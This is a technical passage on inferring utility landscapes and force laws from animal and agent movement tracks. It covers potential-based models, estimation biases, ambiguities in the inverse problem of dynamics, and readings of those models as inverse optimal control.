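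K(x,x′) = h² exp(−|x − x′|²/2λ²) [ I − (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ/λ² ].

The off-diagonal entries of this matrix link Vₓ to Vᵧ so that the curl is zero. This approach also gives φ up to a constant, so the observer can compare the heights of peaks as well as their Laplacians.

*Modeling Magnetic Fields Using Gaussian Processes* (Wahlström, Kok and colleagues) combined this kernel with a similar one for divergence-free fields. From 50 simulated noisy measurements around a magnetised sphere, the combined model estimated the magnetic field with an error of 0.33 A/m, compared with 0.38 A/m for separate kernels. The gain in accuracy was small, but the combined model could also locate the magnetic material. Physics guarantees that the constraints hold for magnets, but the assumption that the field is curl-free might be false for animals, and a curl-free kernel would hide the evidence against it.

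Neural networks offer another way to guarantee a gradient. *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026) treats changes in stance as trajectories through an abstract space. Its network takes a position and a time and outputs a single number, φ(x,t), whose gradient is the predicted next movement. The paper estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the output varies. It also chooses the network's settings by how far its predictions beat simple baselines, a kind of check that the lion and shearwater studies lack.

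Physicists often fit a force field without assuming a potential. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes the simplest method, which is to divide space into cells and average the movement per unit of time in each one. A newer technique, stochastic force inference, needs no cells and works in up to six dimensions, with versions for motion with and without momentum. With the fitted field, an observer can check its curl before deciding whether to describe the motion with a utility function.

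### Choosing the shape of φ in advance

Brillinger's studies of animal movement use simple formulas for the potential. In 2004, Brillinger and colleagues followed a young female monk seal living off the Hawaiian island of Molokai. A satellite transmitter gave 573 positions, some wrong by many kilometres. The researchers kept 173, discarding poorly determined positions and any that would have required the seal to swim faster than 3 m/s.

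The seal repeatedly left the coast to forage on a shallow bank to the southwest and came back to rest, so the model has one attractor for the outward journey and another for the return. Far from each attractor, φ falls at a nearly constant rate with distance, so the pull is about equally strong across most of the bank. The fit used 27 observations and gave a speed towards the attractor of 17.2 km a day (standard error 3.8). That is about 0.2 m/s, roughly a tenth of the seal's usual swimming speed, because most of her swimming did not take her closer to her destination.

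A formula with few parameters gives a numerical estimate and a margin of error from very little data. But the researchers chose the attractors themselves instead of estimating them with the model. They placed the offshore one by eye and used the headland where they had tagged the seal as the other. They also divided the record into trips by eye. They judged the model by visually comparing a simulated journey with the real ones, and stated that they had not checked the assumption about random movement.

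In the same study, one estimate of the noise scale σ is 12.2 and another works out at about 4.8. The researchers suggest that errors in the recorded positions may explain the gap. If the seal's utility were derived from a density map, the choice of estimate would change the inferred heights by a factor of more than six, because they are proportional to σ².

A mixture of Gaussian hills is more flexible, since the tracks themselves determine where the hills are. Gloaguen, Etienne and Le Corff (2015), in *Stochastic differential equation based on a multimodal potential to model movement data in ecology*, use the first-order rule with noise and

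φ(x) = Σ wⱼ exp(−½(x − μⱼ)ᵀCⱼ(x − μⱼ)),

where wⱼ is the height of hill j, μⱼ is its centre and Cⱼ sets its width and orientation. The observer still has to choose the number of hills. *Spatial constraints improve filtering of measurement noise from animal tracks* (2025) uses the same kind of potential in a model that corrects errors in recorded positions, and interprets the centres as possible feeding or resting sites.

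Fitting this φ requires the probability of moving from one recorded position to the next, which has no exact formula. Ecologists usually rely on the Euler method, which assumes that the slope stays the same between readings. The error can be large. Suppose φ = −½kx² and there is no noise, so an animal at x is at x·exp(−kΔ) when the next reading comes after a time Δ. The Euler method expects it at x(1 − k̂Δ), and therefore estimates

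k̂ = (1 − exp(−kΔ))/Δ.

If kΔ = 3, the estimate is only 32% of the true k. The animal had almost reached the waterhole well before the second reading, but the method treats the journey as lasting the whole interval and so underestimates the pull.

Gloaguen and colleagues compared the Euler method with three alternatives on simulated tracks of 500 readings. The Euler method did much worse than the others when readings were 1 or 10 time units apart. At 10 units, every method misjudged the shape of the hills and the amount of noise. Very frequent readings also caused problems, because 500 of them covered too short a period for the simulated animals to explore the landscape.

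The choice of method also changed the maps for two French fishing vessels. For one vessel, with 3,111 recorded positions, Gloaguen and colleagues assumed a map with three hills. The Euler method produced a single connected attractive area that covered almost all of the positions, while the other three methods separated a zone near the harbour from one offshore. A fisheries manager deciding which waters to protect could draw different conclusions from the two maps. The researchers recommend the Ozaki method, which lets the slope change linearly between readings and is about as easy to use as the Euler method. The Ozaki method would also recover k exactly in the waterhole example.

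*An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials* (2026) treats estimating a potential as an inverse control problem and uses public animal-tracking data.

### Separating the landscape from the herd

All of these methods can mistake attraction between agents for attraction to a place. If two elephants 2 km apart walk towards each other and stop when they meet, the field between them points inwards, and a model that ignores interactions infers an attractor at the meeting point. Cobb, Everett and colleagues recognised this limitation and planned to add interactions between agents later.

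De Silva, Zhong and Greene (2026), in *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics*, estimate both influences together. In the first-order version, agent i moves according to

ẋᵢ = f(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ ψ(|xⱼ − xᵢ|)(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other agents. The environmental force f depends on where the agent is, and ψ gives the strength of attraction or repulsion between two agents at a given distance. (The paper calls this function φ, but it isn't a utility.) The researchers write f and ψ as sums of simple local functions with unknown weights, and choose the weights that bring the predicted velocities as close as possible to the observed ones. Because the weights enter linearly, this is an ordinary least-squares problem.

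The two forces can be separated when agents pass through the same place with their companions at different distances, because the push from the landscape is the same each time while the push from the herd varies. This explains why adding runs from new starting positions helped more than recording positions more often. With only one run, more frequent recording barely improved the estimates, even though each run contained several agents.

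The researchers tested the method on simulated systems, with 20 runs of ten agents and 51 observation times for each. Without assuming a formula for either force, they obtained these relative errors:

| System | Environmental force | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled oscillators | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Self-propelled particles | 3.0% | 12% |
| Light-seeking bacteria | 0.006% | 0.02% |

The 12% error arose mainly because few particles came very close to each other, which left little data on the force at short distances. Supplying the correct formula for the environmental force greatly reduced the error in the estimated force in all three systems. For the self-propelled particles, supplying a formula with the wrong dependence on speed made both the estimated environmental force and the predicted tracks very inaccurate.

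These results depend on exact velocities and accelerations, which no collar provides. In a separate test with the oscillators, the researchers added noise of up to 1% to the positions and estimated velocities from the noisy data. Using differences between successive positions gave very inaccurate forces, while a Kalman smoother, which estimates position and velocity together, worked much better.

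De Silva and colleagues also used the data to choose between first-order and second-order models. They fitted eight candidates with different combinations of forces, discarded those that fitted badly, and picked the simplest of those that predicted new tracks about equally well. The procedure found the right model in all four systems they tried. For the bacteria, the correct second-order model had a prediction error of 0.000016, compared with 0.10 for the best first-order one. An observer with enough tracks may therefore be able to test the rule of motion instead of assuming it, at least when the true rule is among the candidates.

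Forces between real animals may not fit the formula for ψ, which only allows agents to pull or push along the line between them. *Topological flowscape reveals state transitions in nonreciprocal living matter* (2025) infers forces from the tracks of starfish embryos, including a component at right angles to that line. This sideways force can make two embryos circle each other, and a potential that depends only on the distance between them cannot produce it.

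The simulations of de Silva and colleagues provide little evidence about how well the method estimates utility maps. For the self-propelled particles and the bacteria, the environmental force depended on an agent's velocity, as friction does, and not on its location. Only the oscillators had an environmental force that depended on position, and an oscillator's "position" is a single number, its phase. None of the tests included a place that attracts agents, such as a waterhole on a plain, so it remains unclear how well the method would separate an elephant's attraction to water from its attraction to other elephants.

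## What a track leaves undetermined even if the force law is true

Suppose an agent obeys ẍ = ∇φ exactly and an observer knows its position at every moment without error. The observer can then work out the gradient of φ at each place and time the agent passed through. Many different utility functions share those gradients, and they can imply different things about what the agent wants.

### Constants, scale and unvisited ground

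Adding a constant, or any function of time alone, to φ leaves its slope unchanged. This is also true under the first-order rule, as *An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials* notes. An observer can therefore compare φ between places at the same moment but not between moments, so an elephant's track cannot show whether the elephant was better off in the wet season than in the dry season.

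The overall scale of φ is also undetermined. An agent with mass m obeys mẍ = ∇φ, so its track gives only the ratio φ/m. Cobb and colleagues set m, the "influence-mass", to 1, but it is unrelated to body weight and cannot be inferred from a track. A lion that turns sharply towards water may want it badly, or it may want it only mildly but respond quickly because its m is small.

The mass could also depend on direction. *A generalization of Szebehely's inverse problem of dynamics* (Sarlet, Mestdag and Prince, 2013) replaces the single mass with a symmetric matrix of constants, which lets more force fields come from a potential. For example, the acceleration field (4y, x) has a curl of −3, so no φ produces it if the mass is 1 in every direction. If the mass is 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, φ = 4xy produces it. Checking the curl of a fitted field therefore tests the utility function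 and the assumption about mass together.

The biggest gap is in the places the agent never went. Suppose an elephant walks round a pond in a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1, so its acceleration is 1 towards the centre. Both φ = −r²/2 and φ = 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre, have this gradient everywhere on the circle, so they produce the same track with the same timing. But the Laplacian on the circle is −2 for the first and +1 for the second, so a map of the Laplacian would mark the elephant's path as attractive in one case and repulsive in the other.

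The same thing can happen on any smooth track. If d is the distance from the track, adding c·d² to φ leaves the slope on the track and the agent's motion unchanged but changes the Laplacian there by 2c, where c can be any real number. In a fixed landscape, the exception is a point where tracks cross, because the observer can see how the slope changes in two directions there.

A prior has to settle what the track leaves undetermined. In *Identifying Sources and Sinks in the Presence of Multiple Agents*, the prior makes the slope vary smoothly and return to zero far from the data. The paper calls this sensible because it amounts to assuming that nothing significant lies where there is no evidence. But an unvisited waterhole then looks neutral whether the elephant avoids it or has never found it.

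### A changing landscape can fit any track

If φ can change with time, the Newtonian rule places no restriction on a single agent. Let a(t) be the agent's observed acceleration at time t, and define

φ(x,t) = a(t)·x.

If an agent's track has acceleration a(t), the function φ(x, t) = a(t)·x has slope a(t) at every place, so ẍ = ∇φ holds at every moment. This works for any track that has an acceleration, including that of a leaf in the wind, so no observation of one agent could contradict the assumption that its acceleration is the gradient of a utility function that can change over time.

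This φ has a Laplacian of zero, so it contains no attractors. Others that fit equally well do. If x*(t) is the agent's position at time t, then for any number k the function

φ(x,t) = a(t)·x − ½k|x − x*(t)|²

has the right slope at the agent's position, because the slope of the extra term is zero there. In the plane its Laplacian is −2k everywhere. Suppose the agent is accelerating east at 0.1 m/s². Setting k to 0.01 per second squared puts a peak of utility 10 m to the east of the agent, while setting it to −0.01 puts a trough 10 m to the west. The observer can explain the whole track by a moving attractor that pulls the agent or by a moving repeller that pushes it.

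More agents do not help if no two of them are ever in the same place at the same time. At each moment, the observer can draw a disc around each agent, small enough that the discs do not overlap. Inside the disc of agent i, let

φ(x,t) = w(x,t) aᵢ(t)·(x − xᵢ(t)),

where xᵢ and aᵢ are the agent's position and acceleration, and w is a smooth function that equals 1 near the agent and falls to 0 at the edge of the disc. Outside the discs, let φ be zero. The slope at each agent then equals that agent's acceleration, so this patchwork fits a herd of any size. The rule restricts the data only when two agents meet, because they must then have the same acceleration. But animals that close together usually react to each other, which makes this a poor test.

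The assumption only constrains the tracks if there are limits on how quickly φ can change. GP-LAPLACE's kernels make a patchwork of tiny discs very improbable, which is why the method could recover smooth landscapes from eight or more simulated agents. The lion study had one animal and a φ that could change with time, so its map depends on the kernels everywhere. Cobb and colleagues set the length scales by maximising the probability of the data under the model. This can find a plausible degree of smoothness but can't show that a utility function produced the accelerations.

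### Two tests for a fixed landscape

If φ does not change with time, the Newtonian rule makes testable predictions. One is that accelerations must be equal wherever a track crosses itself or another track, whatever the speeds (the crossing test). If one elephant walks through a gap in a fence at 0.5 m/s and another runs through it at 5 m/s, both must have the same acceleration there. Friction would make the accelerations differ, because it slows the running elephant more.

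Brückner, Ronceray and Broedersz (2020), in *Inferring the dynamics of underdamped stochastic systems*, fit forces that can depend on velocity as well as position. One of their simulated systems, the Van der Pol oscillator, has a force of κ(1 − x²)v − x, where κ is a constant. At x = 0 this equals κv, so two passes at different speeds have different accelerations and fail the crossing test. The method recovered this force from a short track with added measurement error. They also fitted a force that depends on position and velocity to the track of a breast cancer cell moving between two sites on a patterned surface.

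The other test concerns closed loops. Because ½v² − φ is conserved, the work done by the force, which is the gain in ½v², equals the gain in φ. Around a closed loop φ returns to its starting value, so the total work done by the force must be zero:

∮ ẍ·dx = 0.

An agent that returns to a place must therefore pass through it at the same speed as before.

The loop can also combine pieces of different tracks. Suppose one elephant speeds up from 1 m/s to 1.5 m/s as it walks from A to B. Utility must then be higher at B than at A by ½(1.5² − 1²) = 0.625 m²/s². If another elephant leaves A at 0.5 m/s and takes a different route, it must pass B at √(0.5² + 2 × 0.625) = 1.22 m/s. If it passes at any other speed, no fixed φ fits both tracks.

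Real animals quickly fail these tests. An elephant that stands still at a waterhole one day and walks past the same spot the next has two speeds at the same place. The Newtonian rule is therefore false for nearly any animal if φ is fixed, and impossible to refute with one animal if φ can change freely. A useful version has to let φ change, but only within limits. For example, an observer could assume that φ barely changes within an hour and compare animals that pass the same place within that time. The observer has to choose the length of this window before looking at the tracks, or they could explain away any failure as a change in φ. If the animals also move partly at random, their accelerations will agree only on average, and the test needs many passes through each place.

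### Paths without times

A worn elephant trail shows where animals went but not when. The inverse problem of dynamics is to find a potential that could produce paths of a given shape. Anisiu (2003), in *PDEs in the inverse problem of dynamics*, credits Szebehely with reviving the problem in 1974. Szebehely wanted to determine the Earth's gravitational potential from observations of satellites.

The problem begins with a family of paths f(x,y) = c, with one path for each value of c. For circles around a pond, f could be x² + y². An agent of mass 1 has the total energy E = ½v² + U, where U = −φ, and this energy is constant along each path. Its speed therefore satisfies v² = 2(E − U). To stay on a curved path, the agent also needs a sideways acceleration equal to v² times the curvature of the path. Combining these two conditions gives Szebehely's equation:

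fₓUₓ + fᵧUᵧ = [2(E(f) − U)/(fₓ² + fᵧ²)] · (fₓₓfᵧ² − 2fₓᵧfₓfᵧ + fᵧᵧfₓ²).

The subscripts stand for partial derivatives, so fₓ is ∂f/∂x and fₓᵧ is ∂²f/∂x∂y. E(f) is the energy on each path, which can differ between paths. The left side describes how U changes across the paths. The last bracket depends on how sharply the paths bend and is zero if they are straight.

Sarlet and colleagues explain why the solution is not unique. A track without times doesn't show the agent's speed, so E(f) can be any function. Choosing E(f) still doesn't determine U. The equation describes only how U changes from one path to the next, so the observer can also choose how U varies along one path. Earlier papers sometimes treated E as a constant known in advance, which hides part of the ambiguity.

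For circles around a pond, the general solution is U = g(r) + h(θ)/r², where r is the distance from the centre and θ is the direction. Both g and h are arbitrary, as long as the speed they imply, v² = r·g′(r) − 2h(θ)/r², is real. The function h can make one bank more attractive without changing the shape of the trail, but the elephants would walk faster past that bank, so the difference could be detected by timing them.

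A single path leaves even more freedom. Bozis and Blaga (1995), in *An inverse problem for isolated orbits*, point out that astronomers usually observe one orbit, not a continuous family. The unit circle belongs to the family of concentric circles, but it also belongs to the family x² + cy² = 1, and each family allows potentials that the other does not. A particle can travel round the whole circle under U = −1/r. Another potential makes it swing back and forth along an arc, and a third makes it move along part of the same arc towards the point (1, 0), slowing down without ever arriving. An animal's footprints along the arc would not show whether that point was its goal or somewhere it passed on every swing.

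A potential that fits the shape of a trail keeps an agent on it only if the agent has exactly the right speed, as Sarlet and colleagues emphasise. It therefore predicts that a faster elephant will leave the trail at the first bend, but real elephants can follow a trail at many speeds.

On a flat surface, some potential always fits a smooth family of paths, at least near any given point. *A generalization of Szebehely's inverse problem of dynamics in dimension three* (Sarlet, Mestdag and Prince, 2016) shows that in three dimensions the equations for a family of paths can be inconsistent. The force has to bend each path in two sideways directions, but the agent has only one speed to satisfy both conditions. A family of flight paths can therefore rule out every potential, even without timing data.

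Newton showed that a body can trace an ellipse if it is pulled towards the centre with a force proportional to its distance, or towards one focus with a force inversely proportional to the square of its distance. Suppose an elephant's trail is an ellipse 10 km long and 6 km wide, with its long axis running from west to east, so that its foci are 4 km either side of the centre. Without timing, we cannot tell from the trail's shape whether the elephant is attracted to a waterhole at the centre or to one 4 km further east.

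| | Pull to the centre | Pull to the eastern focus |
|---|---|---|
| Utility at distance r from the waterhole | −½kr² | μ/r |
| Speed at the eastern end compared with the western end | equal | 9 times as fast |
| Share of each lap spent in the eastern half | 50% | 25% |

The positive constants k and μ set the strength of the pull. A few positions with their times would easily distinguish the two explanations.

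An observer who already knows where the attractor is needs less information about timing. When a force always points towards one place, the line from that place to the agent sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The shape of the path then determines the agent's relative speed at every point, so the observer can work out the force up to an overall scale. Anisiu (2004), in *Two- and three-dimensional inverse problem of dynamics*, recounts that Bertrand derived Newton's law of gravity from Kepler's first law alone. That law gives both the shape of the orbit and the Sun's position at a focus of the ellipse.

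### Rotating drifts that occupancy maps hide

Occupancy maps discard timing in a different way. They show how much time an animal spends in each place but not the order of its visits. Under the first-order rule with noise, an observer can convert such a map into utility, but only if the animal's average movement, or drift, follows the slope of φ. Suppose there is another drift b, so that

dx = (∇φ + b)dt + σ dB.

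Adding a drift b creates a flow πb, where π is the long-run density without b. The density stays the same if the flow into every place equals the flow out, so that ∇·(πb) = 0. A drift proportional to the gradient of φ rotated by a right angle meets this condition. It runs along the contour lines of φ, where the density is constant, and a gradient rotated by a right angle has no divergence.

For a waterhole with φ = −½k(x² + y²), the extra drift could be b = ω(−y, x), which carries the animal round the water at a rate ω. The long-run density is the same bell curve for every ω, so an animal that circles its waterhole many times a day can have the same occupancy map as one that never does.

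*An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials* tests this with simulated agents in a landscape with four peaks. The estimator uses only the agents' positions, not the steps between them. As the rotation grew from zero to as much as 85% of the estimated squared strength of the drift, the error in the recovered potential stayed between 0.0048 and 0.0069, with no trend. The estimator can therefore recover φ well even when rotation makes up most of the drift, so an accurate φ may still leave out most of what drives an animal's movements.

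The paper also looks for rotation in the tracks of two African buffalo, Pepper and Cilla, in Kruger National Park. It fits a drift to the steps between positions and calculates the share of the drift's squared strength that no gradient can explain. The share was 46% for Pepper and 54% for Cilla. Taken at face value, about half of the drift's squared strength came from something other than a utility function of place.

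However, pure estimation error would give a similar result, because a field of random arrows in the plane has about as much rotation as slope. The simulated agents without rotation did score zero, but that estimate used 1,000 tracks of about 400 positions each, while Pepper's used one track of 1,725 positions, typically two hours apart. The potential fitted to Pepper's steps also disagreed with the one fitted to the positions (correlation −0.27). These data are too weak to show whether the buffalo tended to circle.

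An observer with infrequent readings can estimate φ from positions but cannot detect rotation that way. Steps can reveal rotation, but estimates based on them become unreliable when the readings are too far apart. In a one-dimensional simulation with 10,000 tracks, the error of the Euler method, which uses steps, rose from 0.0013 to 0.0322 when the interval between readings increased from 0.01 to 1 time unit. The error of the position-based estimator rose only from 0.0007 to 0.0008.

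The order of visits is a more direct check. If a fixed φ and random noise are the only influences, a long track looks statistically the same when played backwards. An elephant that uses three waterholes should complete the circuit A, B, C as often as C, B, A. A strong preference for one direction would show that something else is guiding it. *The Langevin diffusion as a continuous-time model of animal movement* applies its model to three sea lions. The drift in that model follows the gradient of the long-run distribution, so the model cannot represent a habitual circuit even if the data contain one.

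### Position error and missed movements

Real tracks add errors and gaps to all of these ambiguities. The simplest way to estimate an acceleration uses three positions a time Δ apart:

â = (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋)/Δ².

If the position errors are independent with standard deviation ε, the variance of this estimate is (1 + 4 + 1)ε²/Δ⁴ = 6ε²/Δ⁴. With ε = 10 m and readings one second apart, the standard error is about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration due to gravity.

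Longer gaps reduce this error but blur the movement, because the three-point estimate is a weighted average of the true acceleration over a period of 2Δ. An elephant that starts walking and quickly reaches a speed u therefore produces an estimate of at most u/Δ. For this to exceed the standard error of √6 ε/Δ², the gap must be longer than √6 ε/u, which is about 25 seconds for an elephant walking at 1 m/s with a position error of 10 m. The gap must also be much shorter than the walk, or the accelerations at the start and stop will partly cancel out.

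The lion's readings were about 84 minutes apart, so position error matters little for its longer walks, but the track misses most starts and stops. If a lion walks to a waterhole, drinks and returns between two readings, the track doesn't show the trip. If it instead walks 2 km to the water in 40 minutes and stays for several hours, the estimated acceleration is 0.00008 m/s² towards the water at the last reading before the walk, and the same back towards the resting place at the first reading after it. The lion's actual acceleration as it set off would have been thousands of times larger. Under the Newtonian rule, the two estimates suggest a peak of utility somewhere between the resting place and the waterhole, where the lion never stopped.

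When the gaps between readings are short, position errors can also create false attractors. Suppose a collar has fallen off and is lying on the ground. If one reading is too far east by a distance e, the readings before and after it are still correct on average, so the expected acceleration is −2e/Δ². The collar appears to be pulled back to its true position, as if φ were −x²/Δ², with x measured from that position. Recording for longer would only make the observer more confident in the false attractor.

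False friction arises in a similar way. If the observer estimates velocity as (x₀ − x₋)/Δ, the velocity and acceleration estimates share two position errors, which give them a covariance of −3ε²/Δ³. The collar therefore seems to slow down whenever it seems to move. Brückner and colleagues found that this kind of bias grows as Δ⁻³ and that more data cannot remove it. Even with perfect positions, random forces on the agent make the simple method recover only two thirds of the true friction, however short the time between positions.

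To correct this, they use the average of the three positions and estimate velocity as (x₊ − x₋)/2Δ. The position errors in these estimates are uncorrelated with those in the acceleration, so the main biases cancel. They also subtract the bias that the random forces cause. Low (2026), in *Comment on "Inferring the Dynamics of Underdamped Stochastic Systems"*, corrects several errors in the derivations but agrees that position errors must be small compared with the distance the agent moves between readings. For a lion walking at 1 km/h with a position error of 10 m, the error equals the distance moved when readings are 36 seconds apart. While the lion sleeps, the error exceeds the distance moved at any interval.

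## Reading a law of motion as the solution of a planning problem

The force models describe an agent that responds only to the slope of φ at its current position. Suppose an observer fits φ to the track of an agent that plans ahead, without knowing that it does. The fit may still be good, in which case φ must correspond to something in the agent's plan. What it corresponds to depends on whether the agent chooses its velocity or its acceleration.

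### Bellman's equation without steps

Bellman's equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation as its time steps shrink to zero. Suppose an agent at x chooses its velocity u and earns a reward at the rate r(x), minus ½|u|² per unit of time for the effort of moving. The agent discounts future payoffs at a rate γ, so a payoff after a time t is multiplied by exp(−γt), and a larger γ means a less patient agent.

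In a short time dt, the agent collects (r − ½|u|²)dt and its value changes from V to V + ∇V·u dt, which it discounts by 1 − γdt. Bellman's equation becomes

V = maxᵤ [ (r − ½|u|²)dt + (1 − γdt)(V + ∇V·u dt) ].

Cancelling V and dividing by dt leaves the HJB equation:

γV = maxᵤ [ r − ½|u|² + ∇V·u ].

If V were money in a bank and γ the interest rate, the left side would be the interest. For the best move, the immediate payoff plus the rise in V must equal that interest.

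Control theorists use the equation to certify that a plan is optimal for a known reward. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) point out in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* that it works equally well in reverse, to test a candidate reward against an observed path.

### An agent that chooses its velocity

The bracket in the HJB equation is largest when u = ∇V, so the agent moves according to ẋ = ∇V. This is the first-order rule with V in place of φ. Putting u = ∇V back into the equation gives the reward:

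r = γV − ½|∇V|².

The first-order method therefore recovers the planner's value function, up to a constant. To get the reward, the observer also needs to know γ. For the waterhole with V = −½kx², the reward is r = −½k(γ + k)x², which also peaks at the water, but its steepness depends on the agent's patience. If two elephants have the same reward, r = −x², but γ is 1 for the first and 3.5 for the second, then k is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The observer's map would give the first elephant a peak twice as steep, although both want water equally.

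For other landscapes, the reward and the value can have very different shapes. Suppose φ is a single smooth hill, exp(−x²/2), and γ is 0.1. The reward is then 0.1 at the top, about −0.12 at a distance of 1, and almost zero beyond 3. On this reading, a ring of unpleasant ground surrounds the waterhole. A patient elephant would normally set out for water from far away, and the unpleasant ground explains why this one barely moves until it is close.

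The formula also explains why the Newtonian rule made the honeybees' feeder look like a repeller. An observer who uses that rule infers the utility ½|∇V|², which equals γV − r for this planner. If the agent is very patient, γ is close to zero and the observer recovers the reward with its sign reversed. This planner moves quickly where reward is low and slowly where it is high, so it accelerates away from high reward.

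A real track leaves the scale of the reward unknown, because if the penalty for moving is ρ times as large, the same track implies a value and a reward ρ times as large. If random jitter of strength σ disturbs the agent, the reward gains a third term, −½σ²∇²V. Noise keeps pushing the agent off a peak of V, so the reward there has to be higher to produce the same value.

Researchers also do this calculation deliberately, choosing a value function and then working out a problem that it solves. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses it to construct test tasks with known solutions, including some whose value functions have kinks. An elephant's value function would have such a kink halfway between two equally good waterholes, where it could walk either way and do as well, and GP-LAPLACE's smooth kernels would blur that kink.

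### An agent that chooses its acceleration

A planner that obeys the Newtonian rule has to choose its acceleration a, and its state includes its velocity v as well as its position. Let R(x,v) be its reward, ½|a|² its cost of accelerating and W(x,v) its value. The HJB equation is now

γW = maxₐ [ R − ½|a|² + ∇ₓW·v + ∇ᵥW·a ],

where ∇ₓ and ∇ᵥ are slopes with respect to position and velocity. The best acceleration is a = ∇ᵥW. A force F(x) that depends only on position must therefore be the slope of W with respect to velocity, which means that

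W = F(x)·v − B(x)

for some function B of position. If F = ∇φ, the first term is the rate at which φ is rising. The planner's value depends on how fast it is climbing φ, and φ itself need not appear in it at all.

Moreno-Bote (2026), in *The Reward Function and the Least Cost Principle for Gravitation*, uses this argument to find a reward behind any force law of this kind. His "least cost principle" treats the laws of motion as the plan that minimises the discounted total of acceleration cost minus reward. For a particle of mass 1, the reward is

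R = −v·Ḟ − ½|F|² + γF·v + (v·∇B − γB),

where Ḟ is the rate at which the force changes as the particle moves.

For the frictionless elephant, F = −kx. With B = 0, this gives

R = kv² − ½k²x² − γkxv.

The first term rewards speed, the second penalises distance from the water, and the third favours moving towards it. With k = 1, an elephant that starts at rest at x = 3 passes the water at a speed of 3, collecting reward at a rate of 9 there and −4.5 at the turning points. On this reading, the elephant overshoots because it is rewarded for passing the water at speed. The value of its starting state is exactly 0, the same as that of standing at the waterhole forever.

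Changing B can change this interpretation without changing the motion. The reward for standing still at x is −½|F|² − γB(x), which is arbitrary because B is. One choice of B makes all resting places equally good, and another puts the best ones far from the water. Even an observer who knew the elephant's acceleration for every position and velocity could not tell which choice was right.

No choice of B removes the speed term kv². In general this term is −v·Ḟ, and for a force F = ∇φ in the plane, its average over all directions of travel is −½|v|²∇²φ. The Laplacian is negative at an attractor, so this planner gains on average from moving there.

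However, the speed term depends on the assumed cost of accelerating. Moreno-Bote derives the quadratic cost from symmetry, requiring among other things that when particles start to exert forces on each other, the change in cost is the same for a uniformly accelerating observer. The cost of accelerating for an elephant need not have that symmetry. If it were ¼a⁴, the same swinging motion would give a speed term of 3k³x²v², which is zero at the water and grows with distance from it.

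### Gravity as an objective

For gravity, Moreno-Bote keeps the terms that B cannot absorb. One is positive and grows with the relative speed of the two bodies. The other is negative unless the bodies move at right angles to the line between them. Both weaken with distance. He concludes that gravity favours relative motion and nearly circular orbits. For two electric charges of the same sign, the preferences reverse, so the reward favours motion along the line between them.

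For two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart, with relative speed v at an angle θ to the line between them, the two terms add up to

G m₁m₂v²(1 − 3cos²θ)/r³,

where G is the gravitational constant. This is positive only if θ is more than about 55° from the line. Averaged over all directions in space it is zero, because the Laplacian of a gravitational potential is zero in empty space. So the inferred reward favours moving sideways, but it has no general preference for moving fast.

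Moreno-Bote also simulated particles under laws in which gravity weakens slightly faster or slower than 1/r². Newton's law gave the lowest total cost, but this was guaranteed because he had derived the reward from that law. The simulations therefore check the algebra but provide no independent evidence that gravity optimises anything.

The proof that the motion is optimal works by completing a square. With B = 0 and mass 1, the total cost of any path is

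−F(x₀)·v₀ + ½∫exp(−γt)|ẍ − F|²dt,

plus an end term that is the limit of exp(−γt)F·v at late times. The first part depends only on the start. The integral is never negative, and it is zero only if ẍ = F throughout. The Newtonian path is therefore the cheapest as long as the end term vanishes and the total cost is finite. Moreno-Bote assumes that F·v stays bounded, which a collision between two point masses would violate.

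Plans whose swings keep growing can also violate the condition. For k = 1 and γ = 0.1, the running total for x = exp(0.1t)cos t alternates between ever larger gains and losses, so it has no final value to compare with the Newtonian one. Control engineers use similar restrictions. *Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design* (2026) completes the square to show that a controller is optimal, but only among controllers that bring the system to rest at its target. As in Moreno-Bote's formula, the running cost may be negative in places.

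### When φ really is the reward

Another reading of Newtonian motion is that the agent cares only about where it is. Suppose it receives a reward φ(x), incurs a penalty of |a|²/2γ² for accelerating and has a very large discount rate γ. A constant acceleration a moves it an extra distance of ½at² by time t. The discounted gain is about ∇φ·a/γ³, because the discounted total of ½t² is 1/γ³. The discounted penalty is |a|²/2γ³. The gain minus the penalty is greatest when a = ∇φ, which is the Newtonian rule.

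This is only a sketch, but mathematicians have proved versions of it. In *Newton's second law as limit of variational problems*, Mainini and Percivale (2023) show that if the force is a bounded function of time, the best paths approach Newtonian motion as γ grows. They also report an earlier theorem by Liero and Stefanelli for a fixed potential.

Moreno-Bote's formula gives the same result. Choosing B = −γφ gives R = γ²φ − ½|∇φ|² − v·Ḟ, and for an impatient agent the first term outweighs the others. Similarly, for the agent that chooses its velocity, r is close to γV when γ is large, so the inferred landscape has the same shape as the reward. In both cases φ shows what the agent wants from each place if the agent looks only a very short way ahead, unlike a lion that sets out for a pool 2 km away.

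### Rewards that differ by a rate of change

The freedom to choose B is an example of a general ambiguity in the reward. If we add to the reward the rate of change ġ, along the path, of any function g of the state, the undiscounted total changes by g at the end minus g at the start. The agent cannot change where it starts, so if every plan ends in the same state, every plan's total changes by the same amount and the best plan remains the best.

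*On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (Rouot and Lasserre, 2017) states that if an agent can finish anywhere in a target area, g must be zero throughout that area. With discounting, the observer has to add ġ − γg, because exp(−γt)(ġ − γg) is the rate of change of exp(−γt)g. The total then changes by minus the initial value of g, provided that exp(−γt)g tends to zero. The expression v·∇B − γB in Moreno-Bote's reward comes from this. Shaping potentials are the discrete-time version of the same device.

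The agent that chose its velocity had no such free function, because for that agent ġ is ∇g·u, which depends on its action, and the observer had assumed that the reward depends only on position. For the Newtonian agent, velocity is part of the state, so v·∇B is an acceptable state reward. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) finds this ambiguity in linear systems with fewer controls than state variables. A Newtonian agent on a line is such a system, with one control (acceleration) and two state variables (position and velocity).

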